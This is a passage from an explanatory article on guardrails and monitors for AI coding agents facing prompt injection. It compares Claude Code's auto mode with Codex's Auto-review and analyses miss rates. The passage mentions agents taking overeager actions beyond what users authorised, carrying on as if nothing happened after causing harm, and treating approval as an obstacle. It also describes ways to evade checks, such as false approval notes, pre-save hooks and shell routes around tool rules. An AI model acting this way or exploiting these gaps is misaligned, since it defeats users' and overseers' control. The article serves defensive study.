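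Real guardrails may be far from this limit, so a better model reading the same text can still help. Once a guardrail is close to the limit, only new evidence will improve it.

Ray also tested whether models can use the source of an instruction as evidence. The experiment used 123 pairs of tool calls with identical actions and instructions. In one call of each pair, the instruction came from the user. In the other, it came from a tool's output and nobody had authorised it. A judge that saw only the action scored 50%, no better than guessing. When the source was included, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher risk score in 96.7% of pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 56.1%, and a half-billion-parameter model scored 50%, the same as the judge without the source.

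More text also gives an attacker more room to mislead the guardrail. When Ray added a short note to an otherwise unchanged request, claiming that an administrator had already approved it, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges at a fixed alarm threshold. A note like this in a file that both the guardrail and the agent read could mislead both.

### Instructions or a separate check

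*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the source of the tool-call check described earlier, is one of the few studies that compare giving an agent extra instructions with giving the same agent a separate guardrail. Its 580 tasks cover areas such as customer service, email and finance. An agent passes a task if it makes the right tool calls and gives a correct answer.

Safety instructions in the system prompt (the text an operator puts before a conversation) changed the scores of six models by −0.3 to +5.5 points. The guardrails raised scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points, and every model gained more from them than from the instructions. GPT-5.2 Pro had the smallest change in both comparisons, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest.

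With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, 151 tasks failed without the guardrails and 429 passed. With the guardrails, 30 of the 151 passed and 2 of the 429 failed. The formula gives a conditional miss rate of 80% for the original failures (121 of 151). Some of the 30 could have passed by chance, since agents don't behave identically each time, but chance should also have made more than 2 of the 429 fail.

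These results are weaker evidence about attacks. Only 182 of the tasks contain deliberately troublesome tool results, and planted instructions are one of five kinds, which also include error messages and missing data. The agent's most common failure was leaving out a necessary tool call, which one of the three guardrails specifically checks for.

The guardrails may also have had an advantage in the scoring. Naik and colleagues describe them as rule-based, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 applies the rules, and it also helped create the tasks and judged the results. A guardrail might therefore steer the agent towards behaviour that the same model scores highly. The model's judgments did match people's in 56 of 60 sampled cases. Most of the paper's authors work for Vectara, which sells a platform for building agents.

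The two options also used very different amounts of compute. The instructions are text that the agent reads, while the guardrails make three calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before each round of tool use, each including the conversation history. The guardrails did better, but the experiment doesn't show whether the agent could have done as well with the same number of tokens.

#### A reminder, a detector, or both

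*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison, specifically for attacks. It splits a coding agent into two parts. One reads an untrusted bug report but can't change anything. The other runs commands and never sees the report, but receives hints from the first, usually limited to 100 characters. An attacker who wrote the bug report can reach the part that runs commands only through these hints.

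The acting part has two further protections. One is a written reminder to treat hints as background information, not commands. The other is a detector, a separate model call that labels each hint as suspicious or not, which is a small guardrail. Hu and colleagues tested the protections separately and together against attacks that tried to delete a file or add a secret code to one. Each helped, and the combination gave the best balance between security and completed work, so the detector caught some hints that would have got past the agent even with the reminder. The paper reports these results only as graphs for a subset of the tasks, so the size of the extra benefit is uncertain.

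A stronger attack on the complete system provides numbers for the formula. The attacker knew how the system worked and made the reading part copy malicious text into its hints. At least one malicious hint passed the detector in 57 of 232 runs, and the acting part carried out the attack in 11 of those 57. The guardrail comes first here, so the detector's miss rate is 57/232 (25%) and the agent's conditional miss rate is 11/57 (19%). Their product is the overall attack success rate of 4.7%.

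The detector's 25% is a rate per run, and it checked several hints in each run. An attacker needs only one hint to get through. If the detector independently had a 5% chance of missing each hint, an attacker with ten hints would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

When Hu and colleagues reran the 11 successful cases five times each, none of the 55 new attempts succeeded. Many of the tasks seem to carry a small risk, rather than a few being reliably vulnerable. This isn't very reassuring if strangers can submit as many bug reports as they like.

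### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test newer agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The company tested each agent with and without its automatic check on risky actions (auto mode for Claude Code and Auto-review for Codex). It ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand. Outside the test, a successful attack would have done something irreversible, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

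| Agent | Without the automatic check | With the automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% (137 of 720) | 5.83% (42 of 720) |
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average (about 2 of 2,160) | 0% (0 of 720 for each model) |

Anthropic gives the percentages, and the counts of successful attacks follow from them if each model ran the full set. Dividing 5.83 by 19.03 gives an estimated conditional miss rate of 0.31 for Auto-review. However, the two Codex modes may differ in sandboxing, the restrictions on which files and network addresses a command can reach. Auto-review would then get credit for attacks the sandbox stopped. The estimate also compares two separate sets of runs and doesn't follow individual attacks from one mode to the other.

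The test shows almost nothing about what auto mode adds for Claude. Only about two attacks succeeded without it, so even a perfect guardrail could have prevented only those. The planted instructions in APEX-Harm show the same floor effect with GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 5, against which they already had a success rate of zero. No attacks succeeded against Claude with auto mode on, but that result reflects Claude and the guardrail together, and Claude seems to have resisted nearly all of the attacks on its own.

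The 720 runs also provide less information than 720 separate attacks would, because they repeat 72 scenarios ten times each. If all the runs were independent, zero successes would be compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, there would effectively be only 72 trials, and the upper limit would be about 4%. The appropriate limit is probably between the two.

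*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that, on another prompt-injection benchmark, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and 20.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, about 38% would have succeeded within 15. The actual figure is probably lower because some attacks are much better than others, so repeating a bad one doesn't help much.

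It also matters that Anthropic paid for the test and its competitor did worse. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at high effort, so the effort settings don't appear to have put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage. Trajectory Labs supplied the browser connection for both agents, which did not include the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% may already be out of date.

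Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they should normally be more dangerous to other Claude models than to OpenAI's, unless Anthropic had trained its newer models on similar attacks. Willison (2026) writes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that a security researcher later reported a successful attack on auto mode that was not in this test set.

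### Testing a guardrail by assuming the agent has failed

A floor effect also appeared in the evaluation of Parallax, a design that places an independent check between an agent and its tools. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) first tested the design with a working agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every attack with or without the guardrail, so this test could not measure how well the guardrail works.

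Fokou then removed the agent and fed dangerous tool calls directly to the guardrail, as if an attacker had taken full control of the model. The guardrail blocked 277 of 280 (98.9%) and raised no false alarms on 50 harmless actions. A stricter setting blocked all 280 but also 18 of the 50 harmless actions (36%).

The remaining 1.1% is a good estimate of the conditional miss rate only if the 280 calls resemble those an agent would make after a real attack had fooled it. There is reason to doubt the estimate, because early tests exposed gaps in the rules, and Fokou filled them by protecting more files and adding 17 patterns for recognising attacks before measuring the final result. The 98.9% therefore partly reflects how well the rules fit this collection.

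The three calls that the guardrail missed look the most like ordinary work. One deleted a temporary file, another sent data to a plausible address, and the third listed the computer's environment settings. By design, the language model that judged them received no information about the task. This protects it from manipulation, but it also leaves it unable to tell whether such an action belongs in the task. An attack that has already fooled a careful agent probably resembles these three calls more than the 277 that the guardrail blocked. In the Planet Fitness task, for instance, the dangerous command is what the analyst asked for.

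Fifty harmless actions are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even with no alarms in 50 actions, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% per action. Even the 1% rate considered earlier would interrupt many long tasks.

Anthropic reports a similar test with less risk that the rules were fitted to the test cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of those that got past auto mode's classifier. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

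This supports the idea that new evidence can reduce a guardrail's misses. The 7% figure is harder to apply elsewhere because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in normal use.

### When the agent reacts to a block

The formula treats a blocked attack as finished, but the agent may still be pursuing the attacker's goal and can try another way. In the earlier example with independent errors, the guardrail stops 16 of the agent's 20 failures and 4 succeed. If the agent makes one new attempt after each block, and the guardrail again catches 80%, about 3 more succeed. With up to three new attempts, nearly 12 of the 20 succeed in total (20 × (1 − 0.8⁴) ≈ 11.8), even though the guardrail's miss rate for a single call is still 20%.

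Ray uses two imaginary systems to show that ordinary test data can't reveal this problem. Both use the same detector, with the same trade-off between misses and false alarms, and both agents behave identically when nothing blocks them. After a block, one agent stops safely but the other proposes a new violation, so preventing all harm takes more intervention in the second system. Someone who knew the detector's trade-off and had unlimited records of unguarded runs couldn't tell the systems apart, because they differ only after a block.

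Ray then ran a small agent with 7 billion parameters on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. The agent completed 949 runs without a guardrail and 949 with each of two guardrails.

| Guardrail | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

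The smaller judge seems to have a conditional miss rate of 9% (4 of 45), but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls. If each attack needed one call and the agent never retried, blocking 78% of calls at random would have let about 10 of the 45 attacks succeed. Much of the improvement could therefore come from simply stopping the agent from working. The larger judge disrupted the agent's work less, but its effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance.

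In another set of runs, Ray compared the same 389 cases with and without each guardrail. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the guardrail and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22, so the outcome changed in 51 cases for a net improvement of 7.

Some attacks succeeded only with a guardrail, and Ray takes this as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next. Some of these successes may be ordinary variation between runs, and a second set of runs without a guardrail would show how much variation to expect. The agent is also far weaker than current ones and completed only a quarter of its tasks, so current agents may react to blocks differently.

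In the experiment by Naik and colleagues, the guardrail's feedback let the agent complete tasks that a plain block would have stopped. An agent can use this feedback to correct an honest mistake, but if an attacker's instructions are still guiding it, the feedback could also help it find a version of the action that the guardrail allows.

### How to measure redundancy

An operator can find out how much a guardrail repeats the agent's work by running four tests on the same attacks.

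| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | The agent's miss rate, and which attacks it fails to stop |
| Guardrail alone | The guardrail's plain miss rate, and how far its misses overlap with the agent's |
| Agent and guardrail together | The number of attacks that succeed in practice, including the effect of the agent's reactions |
| Guardrail with an assumed agent failure | Whether the guardrail works on dangerous actions that the agent would normally refuse to take |

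Suppose the agent alone fails on 20 of 100 attacks, the guardrail alone also misses 20, and 12 attacks are common to both groups. The guardrail then misses 60% of the attacks that the agent fails on, so 12 attacks should succeed when the two work together. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be 4, so the other 8 are due to the overlap. If 15 attacks succeed in the combined test, the extra 3 come either from the agent's reactions to the guardrail or from chance, and repeating the runs would help to tell which.

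The first two tests can share their data. The operator saves the complete record of every run in which the agent failed, then gives the guardrail what it would have seen at each point. This uses only the guardrail's tokens, because the agent doesn't have to run again. The combined test is still needed because the saved runs don't include the agent's reactions to being blocked by the guardrail.

A guardrail that inspects files is easy to test alone, because it can read the same files as the agent. If the guardrail inspects actions instead, it has nothing dangerous to judge when the agent refuses, so the operator has to supply the action, either by writing it or by running a weaker model on which the attack succeeds. Fokou found that a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, complied with harmful requests that the stronger models had refused. Actions produced by a successful attack are probably more realistic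 than actions written for the test.

It also helps to record why an attack failed. *CodeIPI*, an open benchmark from the British government's AI Security Institute, measures separately how often a coding agent resists a planted instruction and how often it explicitly reports one. An agent that resists without reporting may have recognised the danger and not mentioned it, or may have missed the instruction. If it missed the instruction, the attack might succeed the next time the agent reads more carefully, so the guardrail is less redundant than it appears from the agent's resistance rate.

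The conditional miss rate is hard to measure mainly because good agents rarely fail. If an agent fails 20 times and the guardrail catches 10 of those attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Narrowing this to about 10 points either side takes around 100 failures. An agent that fails on 28% of attacks, as GPT-6 Astra did on APEX-Harm, would produce them in about 360 runs, but an agent that fails on 1% would need 10,000. For the strongest agents, an operator may have to rely on the assumed-failure test, whose attacks are only a guess at what would get through.

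The operator should also run harmless tasks through the same tests. If the agent needlessly refuses 3 tasks in 100 and the guardrail blocks 5, the user could lose between 5 and 8, depending on how many of the same tasks both stop. The worst case is a guardrail that misses the same attacks as the agent but blocks different harmless tasks, because the user loses more work and gets no extra protection.

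## What a guardrail sees and when it acts

In the Planet Fitness task, the analyst asks for the compiled helper by name and the agent runs it without inspecting it. Nobody has read the code, so a guardrail can stop the attack only if it has its own evidence. It can open the file, judge the command against the analyst's request, look up facts the agent never collected, or screen content before the agent reads it. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell guardrails for coding agents, but they disagree about how much of this evidence a reviewing model should have.

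### Reading the file a second time

The simplest guardrail reads each script just before the agent runs it. This mostly repeats the agent's work if the agent has already read the script carefully, but agents often skip that step or read the script too late, as Sonnet 5 did in one of the APEX-Harm runs. In that run, such a guardrail would have had the evidence in time, even if it used the same model as the agent.

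This doesn't work on the compiled helper if the guardrail can only read text, so the outcome then depends on the operator's rule for unreadable files. Blocking them all would stop the helper, but the operator would have to make exceptions for legitimate compiled programs.

A readable script can also load harmful code from another file. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, point out that a request to approve `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. The script may also import a module, which is a separate file of code. A guardrail that opens the script but not the module sees only the module's name.

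### Judging the action without the file

The main check in Claude Code's auto mode does not receive file contents. Anthropic described the system in March 2026 as having two parts. The first is a probe that scans what a tool returns, such as a file, a web page or command output, before the agent reads it. If the content looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the probe still passes it on, but adds a warning that the content is suspect and that the agent should return to what the user asked for.

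The second part acts when the agent proposes a tool call. Claude Code first applies fixed rules, which let the agent read and search files and edit files inside the project folder. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer, go to a classifier, a separate language model. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision and reasons at length only about actions it would otherwise block. If the decision is still no, Claude Code blocks the action.

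The classifier mainly receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results and the agent's written explanations. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the current version also receives the project's file of standing instructions, but not read-only calls such as file reads. The classifier therefore can't tell whether the agent opened a script before running it. It runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, so it may be the same model as the agent, but it receives much less information.

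#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic removes the agent's prose because it could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action. It removes tool results because they can contain planted instructions, and it argues that the classifier rarely needs these results anyway. Suppose a file contains an instruction to post the project's secret settings to a web address "for validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still recognise that the user didn't ask for secrets to be sent to an outside address.

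Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input. This made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic explains that a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's own framing. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

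This test is fairly weak support for the design. The set of real overeager actions had only 52 cases, so each one moves the result by about 2 percentage points, and Anthropic doesn't give the size of the drop. It reports the effect of the two kinds of material together, so either might be responsible. Overeager actions also don't involve an attacker, so the test doesn't show that hiding tool results from the classifier protects it from planted instructions, though the argument for doing so is good.

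#### What the classifier loses

The drawback is that the classifier lacks provenance, the record of where something came from. If the user never mentioned "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up, which can cause false alarms. Anthropic says that auto mode now blocks certain forced deletions when the command identifies the folder only by a variable whose value came from earlier output, because the classifier can't determine what the command would delete. The agent can clear the block by writing out the full path.

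Anthropic has since had Claude Code itself supply the classifier with some of the missing facts, so an attacker who plants text in a file can't choose how those facts are worded. Before running a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether code is about to go to a public or a private destination, as Anthropic explained in August.

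#### The compiled helper in auto mode

Auto mode would probably let the agent run the helper the first time. The classifier has instructions to judge what a command really does, and when the agent writes a script and then runs it, the script's text is in the tool calls. But the colleague wrote this helper, so its code isn't in the classifier's evidence, and wouldn't be even if the helper were plain Python.

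The classifier also has the analyst's explicit request to run the script. Anthropic found that in most of its misses, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as authorisation. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. The classifier could make the same mistake with the analyst's request, because asking for a valuation helper doesn't authorise an email to a stranger.

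Auto mode has a better chance of blocking the second run, because the command now contains the analyst's entire request. The classifier sees this odd argument but not the error message that prompted it, and the command contains no outside address, so the classifier might allow this run too. The probe does scan the error message, but a script that asks for missing input looks ordinary, and the probe could only warn the agent.

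#### When one agent instructs another

When an agent hands part of a job to a second agent, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any action it covers looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction before the second agent starts, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user wanted. Auto mode also checks the second agent's actions as they happen and reviews them all at the end, in case something the second agent read redirected it. If the final review finds a problem, the first agent gets the results with a warning.

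### A reviewer that reads tool results

OpenAI released Auto-review for its Codex agent in April 2026. By default, the agent works in a sandbox that lets it read files, edit files in chosen folders and run local commands, but blocks network access. The agent needs approval to go beyond these limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second Codex agent replaces the user in reviewing these requests. OpenAI separates the reviewer from the agent doing the task because an agent working to finish a task has an incentive to treat approval as one more obstacle.

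The second agent described in OpenAI's *Auto-review* receives considerably more information than auto mode's classifier. It can also make read-only checks to fill gaps in its evidence, though it "does so rarely".

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or that otherwise need approval |
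| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Tool results | No, apart from facts that Claude Code or the operator supplies | Yes, the relevant ones |
| Extra checks | Claude Code looks up a few fixed facts | The reviewer can choose to look |

#### How OpenAI tested it

To measure how often the reviewer blocks the agent unnecessarily, Trębacz and colleagues took requests to leave the sandbox that OpenAI's own users had approved in March 2026. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. After those denials, the agent found a safer alternative 4 times and stopped to ask the user 3 times.

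The 99.1% measures agreement with people, who approve too many requests. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. The user may therefore have been wrong to approve some of the requests that OpenAI's reviewer refused.

OpenAI's real traffic contains few dangerous actions, so Trębacz and colleagues used partly synthetic cases to measure recall, the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer catches. The reviewer caught 90.3% of the overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It caught 99.3% of the prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data.

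If the prompt-injection figure also covers destructive deletions and data tampering, it falls to 90.2%, and the miss rate rises from 0.7% to 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. That may be right, but an operator who cares about deleted files should plan around the higher miss rate.

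The reviewer also caught 96.1% of the cases in the hard part of the MonitoringBench benchmark. Here, a run counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, even one that came after the damage.

The reviewer in these tests was GPT-5.4 Thinking at low reasoning effort. More powerful models were better at recognising risk and working out what the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues also report that people and automated attackers misled the reviewer into approving commands.

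#### The compiled helper under Auto-review

The agent could run the helper inside the sandbox without any review, because running a local script doesn't cross the boundary. If the script then tried to send its email over the network, the sandbox would stop it. If the agent asked to run the script again with network access, the reviewer would have good evidence, including the demand for the analyst's exact words and the failed connection. The reviewer could reasonably refuse without knowing what the code does. It could also examine the file, but it's unclear from OpenAI's description whether it would decompile it.

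In this case the sandbox blocks the theft, and the reviewer only has to leave that block in place. If the operator had given sandboxed commands access to the company's mail system, the script could send the email without triggering a review.

### What the two companies disagree about

Both companies hide the agent's private reasoning from the reviewer. They disagree about whether the reviewer should see tool results, which contain useful facts but may also contain text written by an attacker.

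There is evidence for both positions. Ray found that a short false claim of approval greatly raised the miss rates of most judges, and successful attacks on Auto-review have also misled its reviewer. But Ray's judges needed information about where an instruction came from to tell authorised calls from unauthorised ones, and auto mode improved when Anthropic gave it more context.

The better choice probably depends on the attack. If an agent sends secrets to a strange address, the action is suspicious by itself, so the reviewer loses little by not reading the file that led to it. The compiled helper is harder to catch because the command looks like what the analyst asked for, and the best clue is in the script's output. Trusted software could report such facts to the reviewer, for example that the script tried to open a network connection, without showing it any text the attacker wrote. Anthropic's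 checks on uncommitted work are a small step in this direction.

The published recall figures can't settle the disagreement. Anthropic tested on overeager actions from real sessions, which an employee had refused or someone had later identified as a problem. OpenAI tested on synthetic ones and doesn't say how many. Neither company has published results on the other's cases, so a higher figure could simply mean that the cases were easier.

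The false-alarm figures also have different denominators. Anthropic counted blocks among 10,000 tool calls by its employees, while OpenAI's 99.1% approval rate covers only requests to leave the sandbox. Including the actions that stayed inside raises OpenAI's approval rate to 99.93% and lowers its refusal rate from 0.9% to 0.07%, with the same reviewer.

Trajectory Labs ran the same attacks against both products, but it compared whole systems with different agents. A useful test would keep the agent, the reviewing model and the proposed actions the same, and change only whether the reviewer gets the tool results.

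### Collecting evidence the agent never had

A guardrail with its own tools can decompile the helper, open any modules it imports and find out who last changed it. Of the designs considered here, this one is the most likely to find what is wrong with the helper and stop it before its first run. Decompiling takes time and sometimes fails. Checking the file's history is quicker, but a recent change doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because colleagues change shared files every day for good reasons. If someone has recently replaced the helper with a file that nobody can read, though, it is reasonable to have the guardrail check with the analyst.

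The guardrail can also record what a program does. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds back an agent's file changes until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent gets a list of the files the command changed and can undo the changes. YoloFS also prompts the user before a program opens a sensitive file. It works equally well on compiled programs because it doesn't need to analyze the code.

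Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a command had hidden, destructive side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but YoloFS still held them for the user to decide on. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS (99%) and needed less involvement from the user. Eleven tasks are too few for a reliable success rate, but holding back the changes protects the user even when the agent doesn't notice the damage.

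But the Planet Fitness helper does its harm by email, which a filesystem can't hold back. A guardrail could first run the helper in a sealed copy of the workspace with no network. The guardrail would have to supply a made-up client request, because the script tries to send an email only after it receives a request. A more careful attacker could write a script that does nothing harmful when it detects a test.

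### A gate before the agent reads

People often protect agents by putting untrusted text in quotation marks or tags and telling the agent not to obey it. But the agent then reads the warning and the hostile text together and has to keep them apart. GitHub Next's *Canary* (2026) is an experimental gate meant to avoid this weakness. It reads the content first, then either passes it to the agent or blocks it.

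In the standard setup, three inexpensive models each receive the content and a definition of harm. They have no tools and can answer only "harmful" or "harmless", so a planted instruction that misleads one of them produces only one wrong vote. The verdict is the answer that gets two votes. If the models return invalid output or don't reach a decision, Canary blocks the content.

What a guardrail flags depends on how its policy defines harm. GitHub Next gives the example of a software update that contains a note telling AI reviewers to call the update safe and a new line that runs a script during installation. A policy against prompt injection covers the note and a policy against malicious packages covers the script, so an operator who wants protection from both needs both policies.

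GitHub Next tested Canary on 400 updates to Python packages and 190 records of conversations with AI models. Half of the 590 items were harmful. The best group of three cheap models missed 4 of the 295 harmful items and Claude Opus 4.8 alone missed 3, so they did about equally well. Neither blocked any of the 295 harmless items, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%, and it could be higher for ordinary office files. The harmless conversations were attack records with the attack removed, unlike an analyst's documents.

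All 590 items were text, so the results don't show how Canary would handle a compiled helper. If the models disagreed about what it was, the default would be to block it, but they might agree that it was harmless. The agent can also run the helper without reading it, so a gate that covers only what the agent reads would never check the file. The operator would have to apply the same gate before the agent runs a file, too.

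Like Canary, auto mode's probe examines content before the agent reads it, but it warns the agent instead of blocking the content. A false alarm therefore does less damage, because the agent still has the document and can do the work. Blocking protects an agent that would have ignored the warning, but a warning is probably enough for one that already resists nearly all planted instructions.

### When the verdict arrives

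If a parallel or later check finishes after the harmful action, the operator has to repair the damage, and repairs often fail. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 207 of which described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Where they could tell whether the user recovered, 31% of cases were easy to fix, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved permanent loss of some or all of the data. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. A check that runs afterwards should therefore examine the files directly rather than rely on the agent's account.

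Late checks are more useful when file changes can be held back until the check finishes. An operator could let a command run in YoloFS while a slow guardrail examines the script, then accept the changes only if the script passes the check. The agent loses little time, and the real files stay unchanged in the meantime. This doesn't work for reading a password or sending an email, which must be checked beforehand.

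#### Why a verdict expires

A guardrail's verdict on a file applies only to the version it examined. If the guardrail approves the helper and the colleague then replaces it, the agent runs unchecked code. Some of the APEX-Harm attackers swapped files while the agent was working.

The guardrail can avoid running a file that changed after inspection by recording a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and comparing it immediately before the file runs. Someone could still change the file between the comparison and the run, so it is safer to run a private copy of the version the guardrail examined. Both methods also have to cover imported modules, because a change in one can make an unchanged script dangerous.

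Checking that a command still matches its approval isn't enough, because what the command does can change while its wording stays the same. In *Approval Laundering*, a working draft, Wang (2026) gave Claude Code permission to run one exact command that saves changes to a code repository. The repository contained a script that runs automatically before each save and adds every changed file. In 9 of 20 runs, the approved command saved a change that the approval didn't cover. Wang planted the script, so the experiment doesn't show how common this is.

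In auto mode, Claude Code reuses the classifier's approval of a connection to a network address only until new content enters the conversation, according to Anthropic. The new content could include an instruction that changes what the agent tries to send there. An operator could apply the same rule to scripts, but an agent that constantly reads files would trigger many repeat checks.

### Actions that no check covers

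A guardrail can't evaluate an action that never passes through it. *guardscope* identifies 15 routes by which an agent's decisions can take effect and determines which of them a check would cover, depending on where it is placed in the system.

In its simplest form, a gateway between the agent and its remote tools covers only one route. A check inside the agent's own software covers five. A check in the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls access to files and the network, could cover 13. Five routes, including programs that keep running after the agent's command has ended, bypass every check outside the kernel, so adding more checks there doesn't close them.

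But the kernel has less information about what each action means. It can record that a program opened a file or contacted an address, but not which of the user's requests led to the action or what the program sent. A check in the agent's software has the tool's name and the details of the call, so it can assess more of the actions it covers.

The researchers then ran the same 15 scripted actions with checks in different places. A gateway and a check in the agent's software together covered all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which wrote files, started programs, used the network or read credentials. ActPlane, a kernel-level product, covered seven of those eight and none of the tool calls. Adding it to the other two checks would therefore have covered 14 of the 15 actions. But the actions used only 4 of the 15 routes, and the experiment didn't test whether a check could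 recognise an attack.

In the Planet Fitness task, a check in the agent's software covers the command that starts the helper script but not the email, which the script sends over its own network connection. To catch the email, the operator would need a kernel-level check or a filter on all outgoing traffic.

The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected show similar gaps in practice. Agents usually have built-in tools for reading and editing files, and the software around the agent can apply rules to each tool. They also have a shell, which runs almost any command. In 77 of the 290 reports, shell commands bypassed the rules on built-in tools. For example, an agent that couldn't open a file with its reading tool could display it with the shell command `cat`.

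Many products also compare shell commands with a list of dangerous ones. In 52 reports, this failed because the filter checked a command's wording rather than its effect. A filter that blocks the usual delete command doesn't stop a line of Python from deleting the same file. These counts can't show how often agents misuse files, since people mostly report failures. Only 21 of the reports involved planted instructions, so most of the problems weren't attacks. An attacker could still use the same gaps.

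Users also create gaps. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. Under that rule, the agent could run a helper compiled from Python with full network access and no review. Auto mode suspends such broad rules while it is on, so these commands still go to the classifier.

Auto mode has a different gap, because it lets the agent edit files in the project folder without a check by the classifier. Anthropic's reason is that programmers can review these edits later with version control, which records every change to a project. Later review works for source code, but it doesn't keep secrets from being read in the meantime. In APEX-Harm, some agents wrote a confidential client code into a shared folder where the wrong colleague could read it. If the shared folder is inside the project, the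 classifier doesn't check the edit, and undoing it later won't help if the colleague has already read the file. An operator can require approval for edits in such folders, but the user then has more prompts to answer.

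## When several inspectors are better than one

A guardrail can check the right action and still misjudge it. Several inspectors may catch what one misses, but how much they help depends on how the operator combines their verdicts and how often they make the same mistakes.

### Three ways to combine verdicts

Suppose three inspectors examine every file. Each misses 20% of the dangerous files and flags 2% of the harmless ones, and we assume for now that their errors are independent. The operator can block a file when any inspector flags it, when at least two do (a majority), or only when all three do (unanimity).

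If one flag is enough to block a file, a dangerous file gets through only when all three inspectors miss it, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But any inspector can also block a harmless file by mistake, so the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 5.9% (1 − 0.98³). If all three must flag a file to block it, the false-alarm rate falls below 0.001% (0.02³), but a dangerous file gets through when any one of them misses it, which happens 48.8% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

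A majority vote among three inspectors produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single inspector. A dangerous file gets through only if at least two inspectors miss it, so the miss rate is 10.4% (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). The same calculation for harmless files gives a false-alarm rate of 0.12%.

False alarms add up over a whole task. With 48 tool calls to check, a single inspector would needlessly interrupt about 62% of harmless tasks. A panel that blocks a call when any inspector flags it would interrupt about 95%, and a panel that blocks only when a majority flags it would interrupt 5.5%.

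These figures assume independent false alarms. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) proves that, even without that assumption, the overall false-alarm rate is at most the sum of the separate rates when any one check can raise the alarm. If the checks are independent and each has the rate α, the overall rate for K checks is exactly 1 − (1 − α)ᴷ. The paper states the upper bound for one rule applied to K pieces of an agent's work, but it also applies to several inspectors. Three inspectors on 48 calls make 144 checks, so guaranteeing false alarms in at most 5% of harmless tasks requires each inspector to flag at most about 0.035% of harmless calls.

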